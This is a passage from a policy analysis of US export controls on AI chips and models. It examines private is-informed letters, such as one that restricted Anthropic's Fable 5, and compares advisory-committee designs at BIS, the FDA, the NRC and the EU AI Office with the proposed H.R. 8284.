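Commerce was sending is-informed letters long before Fable 5. It has used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. In April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and the public found out when Nvidia told its investors. That August the government let some sales resume.

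A letter lets BIS act against a single product immediately, without alerting other buyers, who might stock up. But outside experts get no draft to comment on and may not know the letter exists. A letter that names a product also gives them little to correct. Engineers could at least check the numbers in BIS's 2022 chip limits, but Lutnick's letter named two models and set no threshold, so other developers couldn't tell whether their models might be next.

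Other developers still had to pay attention. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for them to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing open rules that apply to everyone.

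### When advice carries weight

Advice is most likely to influence officials when they have already decided to impose a control and need to make it work. BIS accepted help from its Information Systems committee in defining TPP because a clearer definition served its own purpose. Comments on the November 2026 rule could have a similar effect, because an engineer who shows that 12 million TPP is the wrong limit, or that "linked" data centres need a better definition, is helping officials make the rule work.

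An expert's evidence carries much less weight when leaders are using an export control to bargain. In November 2026 Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department had been investigating the company since 2024. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If Trump was right about the reason, more research on smuggling would not have led the department to act sooner.

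Leaders can also use a new control to gain leverage. BIS released the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that he often threatens Beijing with technology restrictions before such meetings. It also reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure to show that it was dealing with smuggling, which could explain the timing just as well.

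Technical work did seem to have some influence late in the Fable 5 case, when Anthropic needed a fix that the government would accept. Political leaders can impose a restriction without much evidence, but they may want expert backing before they lift it, because they will be blamed if something goes wrong. This is only one case, however. Leaders also cared enough about all three decisions to make them personally, so the decisions are weak evidence about the thousands of licences and technical amendments that never reach a cabinet member.

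### The case for letting politicians decide

Elected leaders have a good reason to overrule technical advisers. An export control can affect prices, jobs, alliances and the risk of a wider conflict, and someone has to weigh these against each other. A chip engineer can estimate how much computing power the Affiliates Rule would keep from listed companies, but her expertise doesn't qualify her to judge whether that outweighs a year's supply of rare earths to American factories. Congress gave the President authority over exports, and voters can hold him responsible for how he uses it, which they can't do with a professor on ETTAC.

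This defence best fits the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, since the government reportedly got something valuable in return. But a leader making a trade needs to know what he is giving up, and experts can help with that. When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated only the effect on paperwork, which was 245 fewer licence applications over the year. It published no estimate of what the affiliates of listed companies might buy in that time.

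The H200 decision was partly a political choice about whether to accept some risk in return for revenue and influence. But the officials' argument also depended on a prediction that sales would slow China's own chip industry. Economists and people who study that industry can test this prediction, and early sales figures give it little support.

The argument from trade and diplomacy hardly applies to Fable 5. Kessler defended the letter as the result of a risk evaluation, which is technical work that other experts could check if they had access to it. When the committee asked who had done the evaluation, he named the office responsible for such assessments.

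## When do agencies follow their advisers, and which designs give advice more weight?

Researchers need both the advice and the decision to measure how often an agency follows its advisers. BIS publishes its rules but almost none of its committees' advice, so the best measurements come from other regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, has an unusually good public record because its outside advisers usually vote in open meetings.

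### How often the FDA agrees with its committees

When a drug raises difficult questions, the FDA may seek advice from a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. At the meeting, the company and FDA staff each present their reading of the trials, and members of the public can speak. The committee then votes on questions the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the vote does not bind the agency.

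In a 2019 *Milbank Quarterly* article, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross compared drug advisory committees' recommendations with the FDA's subsequent decisions from 2008 to 2015. The agency went against its advisers 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements it took the more restrictive course, for example by turning down a drug the committee had supported.

In a similar study, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023, Daval, Teng and colleagues reviewed 409 drug committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. The agency approved the product after 97 per cent of favourable votes and 33 per cent of unfavourable ones.

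The two studies seem to conflict, since the FDA looks stricter than its advisers in the first and more lenient in the second. Timing may explain part of the difference. If a committee backs a drug and the FDA asks the company for another trial, the agency has disagreed with its advisers that year, but the same case can count as agreement if the company runs the trial and wins approval two years later. The studies also cover different years and may have classified votes differently. The safest reading is that the FDA usually follows its committees, though the exact rate depends on how researchers count.

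### Why agreement does not prove influence

An agency and its advisers can agree without either affecting the other. Suppose a committee and FDA staff each support 75 per cent of drugs, chosen at random. They would agree about 62 per cent of the time by chance, both supporting about 56 drugs in every 100 and both rejecting about six. In practice, committees and staff also read the same trial results. If a drug clearly works, both will probably support it, and the FDA would have approved it without a meeting.

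Agencies can also influence their advisers. FDA staff write the briefing papers and the questions, and a committee that has just read the staff's doubts about a drug may vote against it for that reason. Researchers who count only votes and decisions would wrongly conclude that the committee had changed the agency's position.

A better test would focus on cases where the staff and the committee disagreed. The FDA publishes the staff's papers before the meeting, so a researcher can often work out which way the staff were leaning and check whether the decision moved towards the committee's vote. Even then, new data that arrived after the meeting might explain the shift. Nobody outside government could run this test on BIS.

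The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how far an agency can depart from public advice. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug through accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the committee about, relying on the drug's effect on a protein in the brain. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* study. Two House committees investigated and published a critical report in December 2022. The advisers' vote gave the investigators a clear point of comparison for the FDA's decision.

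The FDA also controls how often it asks for advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 each in 2020 and 2021. An agency could raise its agreement rate by skipping meetings where it expected its advisers to disagree, although these figures don't show that the FDA did this.

Congress has put some limits on that freedom. If a drug contains an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, the agency must refer the drug to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. Once a committee has made a recommendation, the official in charge has 90 days to tell the company the final decision or why there isn't one yet. The official can still reject the advice, but must record the reasons for any final decision.

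### The reactor committee that Congress made compulsory

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has less choice about consulting its advisers. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. Its report becomes part of the application's record, and the public can read all but the classified parts.

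Congress wrote those rules after an agency hid its advisers' doubts. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The Commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Members of Congress found out, and in 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required its reports to be public.

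The committee can also look into safety questions on its own initiative. Members who disagree with their colleagues may attach separate comments to a report, which lets outsiders see where the experts differed. NRC staff usually answer the committee's letters in writing, although the Act does not require it.

Agreement is harder to score here than at the FDA. The committee writes letters, often with conditions and suggestions. A reactor designer may also change a pump or a calculation during the review to satisfy a member, which can leave no disagreement to count in the final letter. A researcher who looked only at final letters could miss most of the committee's influence.

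In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee was to focus on licensing issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also set an 18-month deadline for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors.

Supporters of the order can point out that a committee of 15 part-time experts adds little by reviewing a standard design for the fifth time. But the officials who decide which features are routine may be the same ones whose work the committee is supposed to check. The order could narrow the reviews and remove optional work, such as studies the committee starts itself, but it could not abolish the review of each power-reactor application, because Congress requires it.

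ETTAC has weaker legal protection. Congress requires BIS to have the committee but not to bring it any particular decision. If a president ordered BIS to reduce ETTAC to its legal minimum, the committee could continue to exist without ever discussing a chip rule.

### Why governments create committees

Political scientists have long suspected that agencies set up advisory committees not only to learn things. In *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001), Steven Balla and John Wright argued that committees also help legislators control an agency after passing a law. Legislators can't follow every technical decision, but they can arrange for the agency to keep hearing from the groups that mattered when they wrote the law, and those groups can warn them if the agency departs from what they intended. Balla and Wright found that appointments to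 the council that advises the Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water were broadly consistent with this idea.

By this account, the weight an agency gives advice depends heavily on who chooses the advisers and whether they can talk to Congress. ETTAC does poorly on both counts because the Secretary of Commerce appoints and dismisses its members, and they sign nondisclosure agreements.

In *Making Policy Public* (2014) and earlier work on the FDA, Susan Moffitt argued that officials may choose to consult in public when they need other people to carry out a policy, and when a mistake could damage the agency's reputation. The FDA can approve a drug with a dangerous side effect, but doctors have to recognise it in their patients. A public meeting helps teach them about it. If something later goes wrong, the agency can also show that it took outside advice.

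BIS depends on other people at least as heavily as the FDA does, because exporters and data centres do most of the checking. If Moffitt is right, BIS therefore has a practical reason to explain its thinking in public. But unlike the FDA, BIS has some listeners who want to defeat its policy. A smuggler who learns which chip BIS will restrict next can buy it before the restriction takes effect.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff questioned whether advisers can keep science and policy apart. She studied committees at the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA and found that advisers regularly made judgements on questions the evidence could not settle. Calling a judgement "science" protected it from political challenge, so people argued over where science ended and policy began. She thought advice worked best when scientists and officials could negotiate that boundary, not when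 officials expected experts to give a neutral answer.

BIS's rule on "linked" data centres is an example. Engineers can measure how much data passes between Selat's two sites, but how much should make them count as one site depends on whether BIS would rather catch more evasion or burden fewer ordinary customers. A committee made up only of engineers would probably still answer that question, and in doing so would make a policy choice that nobody had asked it to make.

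### The EU's panel and its alerts

The European Union has tried a design in which experts can start a process themselves. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the European Commission power over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Commission uses that power through its AI Office. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the office.

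The Commission selects the panel's members for their scientific or technical expertise and must ensure fair gender and geographic representation. Members must be independent of any company that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, and each must publicly declare their interests. ETTAC's company members, by contrast, are there to represent outside interests.

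In March 2025 the Commission adopted the detailed rules for the panel, and from June to September it invited applications for up to 60 places with two-year terms. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is still very little evidence for judging the design.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert". It may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the Act's stricter category for models with "systemic risk". Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, offers its model in Europe, and panel members find that users can easily get it to write working attack code. The case could then go through these steps:

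1. The panel writes an alert that identifies a contact at Halden, describes the facts and gives reasons for its concern.
2. The AI Office informs the board of representatives from the EU's member states.
3. The Commission may ask Halden for documents. If those don't settle the matter, it may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel.
4. If the tests confirm a serious risk, the Commission may require Halden to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

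The panel can make the Commission consider a written, reasoned concern, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to agree, since it uses "may" at the third and fourth steps. The sequence still differs considerably from the Fable 5 letter, in which Commerce imposed the restriction first and gave Anthropic no reasons.

Alerts are also one way to deal with ageing thresholds. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which makes it subject to the stricter rules. If a model below that threshold is just as capable, the panel can alert the Commission, which can then designate the model individually. The US control on model weights gave outside experts no comparable way to bring a small, powerful model to BIS's attention.

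### What H.R. 8284 would change

The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (H.R. 8284), which Representative McCaul introduced in the U.S. House on 15 April 2026, would require BIS to have eight technical advisory committees. One would cover computing, including chips, AI and quantum technology, and another would continue to cover emerging technologies. The other six would cover biotechnology, automation, aerospace, advanced materials, weapons of mass destruction, and regulations and procedures. The committees' duties would include advising on technical limits and on how far "existing and proposed" controls achieve their aims, so BIS would find it hard to claim that an unfinished rule was outside their remit.

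The bill would reserve a third of every committee's seats each for national security experts, industry specialists and academics, with three-year terms. ETTAC's ten listed members in March 2026 were split almost evenly between universities and companies, so BIS could comply by adding five security experts, without removing anyone. But the bill does not define a national security expert. BIS could count a defence contractor's employee as either a security expert or an industry specialist, and a committee could meet the quota with two-thirds of its members working for companies. The bill also has no rules on financial disclosure or recusal.

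Each committee would have to meet at least once every 120 days. That is already the expected interval under ETTAC's charter, but BIS seems to have missed it by months in 2025 and 2026. A legal duty would be harder to ignore than a charter, though the bill sets no penalty for missing a meeting. Eight committees meeting three times a year would hold 24 meetings, which would cost about $220,000 and take 2.4 staff years if each committee had ETTAC's present budget. The bill provides no money for this. Senator Andy Kim, who sponsored the Senate version, has said he will seek more for BIS through the annual spending bills, according to the Office of Sen. Kevin Cramer's *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*.

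Under the bill, Commerce would have to send the minutes of every advisory committee meeting to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee within 30 days. At least once a year, each advisory committee would also send an assessment and recommendations to those two committees and to the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. At present, ETTAC's advice goes up through BIS, where an official can take no action on it. With the bill in force, a senator who had read ETTAC's warning about unlinked data centres could ask the Under Secretary at a hearing why he had ignored it.

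The public would still see very little. BIS would have to keep a web page listing each committee's members and meeting schedule, but the bill doesn't require it to publish the minutes or recommendations, or to reply to the advice. Members would sign nondisclosure agreements covering "policy deliberations", so they couldn't tell a reporter that BIS had rejected their advice.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to publish the factors that licensing officers should consider under the presumption of denial. Outside experts could then criticise those factors, even though the applications would stay confidential.

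### Sixty days, counted from when?

The bill would also limit is-informed letters, which Rep. McCaul called "shadow regulations" in remarks his office published. He complained that one company might receive a private restriction while its competitor carried on without knowing the rules had changed, and that BIS made these decisions without hearing from the other departments. His office and the Senate sponsors present the bill as a solution to both problems, but its text does less than they suggest.

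The requirement for interagency review applies to any licence or other authorisation that BIS considers "pursuant to" a letter. If BIS sent Nvidia a letter saying that it needed a licence for a new chip, Defense, Energy and State would review Nvidia's application, but they would not necessarily have a say in whether BIS sent the letter.

The time limit has a similar gap. O'Kane (2026), in *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*, describes the bill as requiring BIS to enforce letters publicly or terminate them within 60 days, and Cramer's office describes it similarly. But in the bill's text, the 60 days run from when BIS issues "a license or other authorization", not from when it sends the letter. If courts read this literally, a company that received a letter but never got a licence could remain under a private restriction indefinitely. Courts might read the provision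 more generously in light of its purpose, but Congress could avoid the dispute by changing a few words.

BIS could also keep a letter in force by publishing the letter itself in the Federal Register, without turning it into a general rule. Competitors of the chip company that received the letter could then see what BIS is worried about, but the letter would still bind only that company. McCaul told colleagues that controls must apply to everyone "evenly and fairly", which publication alone would not achieve.

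O'Kane links concern about such letters to the one that led Anthropic to suspend two models. McCaul had introduced his bill two months before that letter, so the letter can't have been his original motive. The 60-day limit would not have helped Anthropic much, because 60 days from the letter of 12 June would have ended on 11 August, and Commerce had lifted the last controls by 30 June. The limit could have made more difference to Nvidia's H20 chip. If the 60 days had started with the government's letter in April 2025, BIS would have had to publish the restriction or let it lapse by the end of June, and it did not allow sales to resume until August. By then, however, the public already knew about the restriction from Nvidia.

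### From 43–1 to an uncertain finish

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8284 by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, after adopting an amendment from McCaul by voice vote, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same session, it approved other bills that could affect expertise at BIS. One, approved by 42 votes to 2, would let the Under Secretary appoint certain staff to attract highly qualified experts. Another, which passed without opposition, would have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the chip controls on China are working.

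In June McCaul put forward a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the structure of eight committees but changes several of the provisions that would have made them hard to neglect:

| Provision | Bill as introduced, April 2026 | Amendment text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Equal thirds | Members from all three groups, in any proportion |
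| Meetings | At least every 120 days | Same |
| Minutes | To two congressional committees within 30 days | No such duty |
| Annual assessment | To four departments and Congress | Same |
| Web page | Members and meeting schedule | Members only |
| Changes after two years | Commerce may add committees or adjust their topics | Commerce may revise the number of committees or adjust their topics |
| Is-informed letters | Interagency review of licences, 60-day limit | Same |

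The change to membership would let BIS appoint two security experts, two academics and 20 company employees. The change to the number of committees could matter more. The April text would have let Commerce only add to the eight committees, but the June text would apparently let it reduce them, so a future Secretary could close an inconvenient committee after two years. Some of the changes may date from the amendment the committee adopted in April.

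McCaul's text probably never reached a vote as part of the defence bill. The House Rules Committee chose which amendments members could debate, and the one McCaul leads on its list concerns the testing of unmanned systems. The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). By then, Kim and the Republican Kevin Cramer had introduced a Senate version of McCaul's bill. In late August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the April committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 8284.

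A bill can also enter the final defence package when House and Senate leaders negotiate a common text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December those leaders cleared three other export-control measures for inclusion. One was the Chip Security Act, which proposes location checks on exported chips. It is unclear whether they also cleared McCaul's bill. Clearance makes a measure much more likely to become law but doesn't guarantee it. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got another chip bill removed from the defence package.

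H.R. 8284 lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends. The next Congress meets on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). McCaul did not seek re-election, so another member would have to reintroduce the bill in the House. Support from both parties makes that plausible, and Kim will still be in the Senate.

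### Five designs compared

| Design | Who sets the agenda? | Who sees the advice? | Must the agency reply? | Does advice trigger a step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's ETTAC | BIS, whose federal officer approves every agenda | BIS and whomever it chooses to show | No | No |
| FDA drug committees | The FDA, which picks the products and writes the questions | The public, apart from protected information | It must record the reasons for its final decision | A 90-day limit for a decision or an explanation of the delay |
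| NRC reactor committee | The law for power-reactor applications, the NRC for referrals, and the committee for its own studies | The public, apart from protected information | Not by law, though staff usually do | Yes, the report must go into the licensing record |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office for requests, the panel for alerts | The AI Office, which informs member states before the Commission acts on an alert | The Act sets no duty to reply | An alert may lead to an investigation |
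| H.R. 8284 as introduced | The law for broad topics, with BIS still running the meetings | Four departments and two congressional committees | No | No |

Drug approvals and chip controls differ too much for one agency's rate of agreement with its advisers to prove which design would work at another. But the table shows that BIS can drop advice unnoticed much more easily than the NRC, whose committee must report on every new power reactor. H.R. 8284 would mainly make it harder to hide advice from Congress. BIS would still control what the committees discuss at their meetings.

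A duty to reply would probably be the easiest addition. BIS could answer each recommendation in a page, classify the answer where necessary, and send it to the same two congressional committees. Officials who must explain in writing why they rejected a warning may take it more seriously, although they may also learn to write uninformative replies.

Courts give duties to respond to advisers more force at the FDA and the NRC than they could at BIS. A company or campaign group that challenges a drug or reactor decision can point to expert advice in the record and argue that the agency ignored it without good reason. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of court review. If BIS gave its advisers a poor reply, Congress would usually have to provide the remedy.

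### Delay, secrecy and capture

Compulsory advice delays decisions. If a committee met every 120 days and had to review each AI chip licence, applications arriving at random would wait an average of 60 days for the next meeting. BIS licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, so this wait could nearly double the total time. A reactor takes years to license and build, so an advisory committee's review adds proportionately less delay. For BIS, compulsory advice makes more sense for rules that will last for years, or for a few unusually large licences, than for Northfield's order of 100 servers.

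Even for rules, BIS may sometimes need to act before a committee can meet. Congress could let it issue an urgent control immediately and require the committee to review it within, say, 60 days. This arrangement would have suited the Fable 5 case. The risk is that the agency would start labeling routine controls urgent.

Publishing advice can also give buyers time to stockpile, but BIS could avoid most of this by releasing the committee's vote and a summary only on the day a rule took effect. Intelligence sources and companies' unreleased designs would still have to stay secret. H.R. 8284 is more cautious and sends minutes to Congress, but even that may make committee members less frank. A chip designer who expects congressional staff to read her words may hesitate to admit that her company could get around a proposed limit in six months.

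The more weight a committee's advice carries, the more reason companies have to try to influence it. If its report could delay a rule or start an investigation, they would care much more about who wrote it than if officials ignored it. The EU deals with this by excluding anyone who isn't independent of AI providers. If BIS excluded everyone employed by a company its rules affect, ETTAC could lose up to half its listed members and much of its knowledge of how firms make and sell chips.

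Equal thirds would keep that knowledge and, at least formally, limit industry's share of the votes. They could also lock in the wrong balance of interests. Balla and Wright's argument implies that a committee's membership tends to preserve the interests that were strong when legislators designed it. McCaul's three groups reflect the debate of 2026, between companies that want to sell chips, researchers who study them and security experts who want to deny them to China. The resulting rules also affect cloud customers in Malaysia, foreign-born researchers and small exporters, none of whom would be guaranteed a seat.
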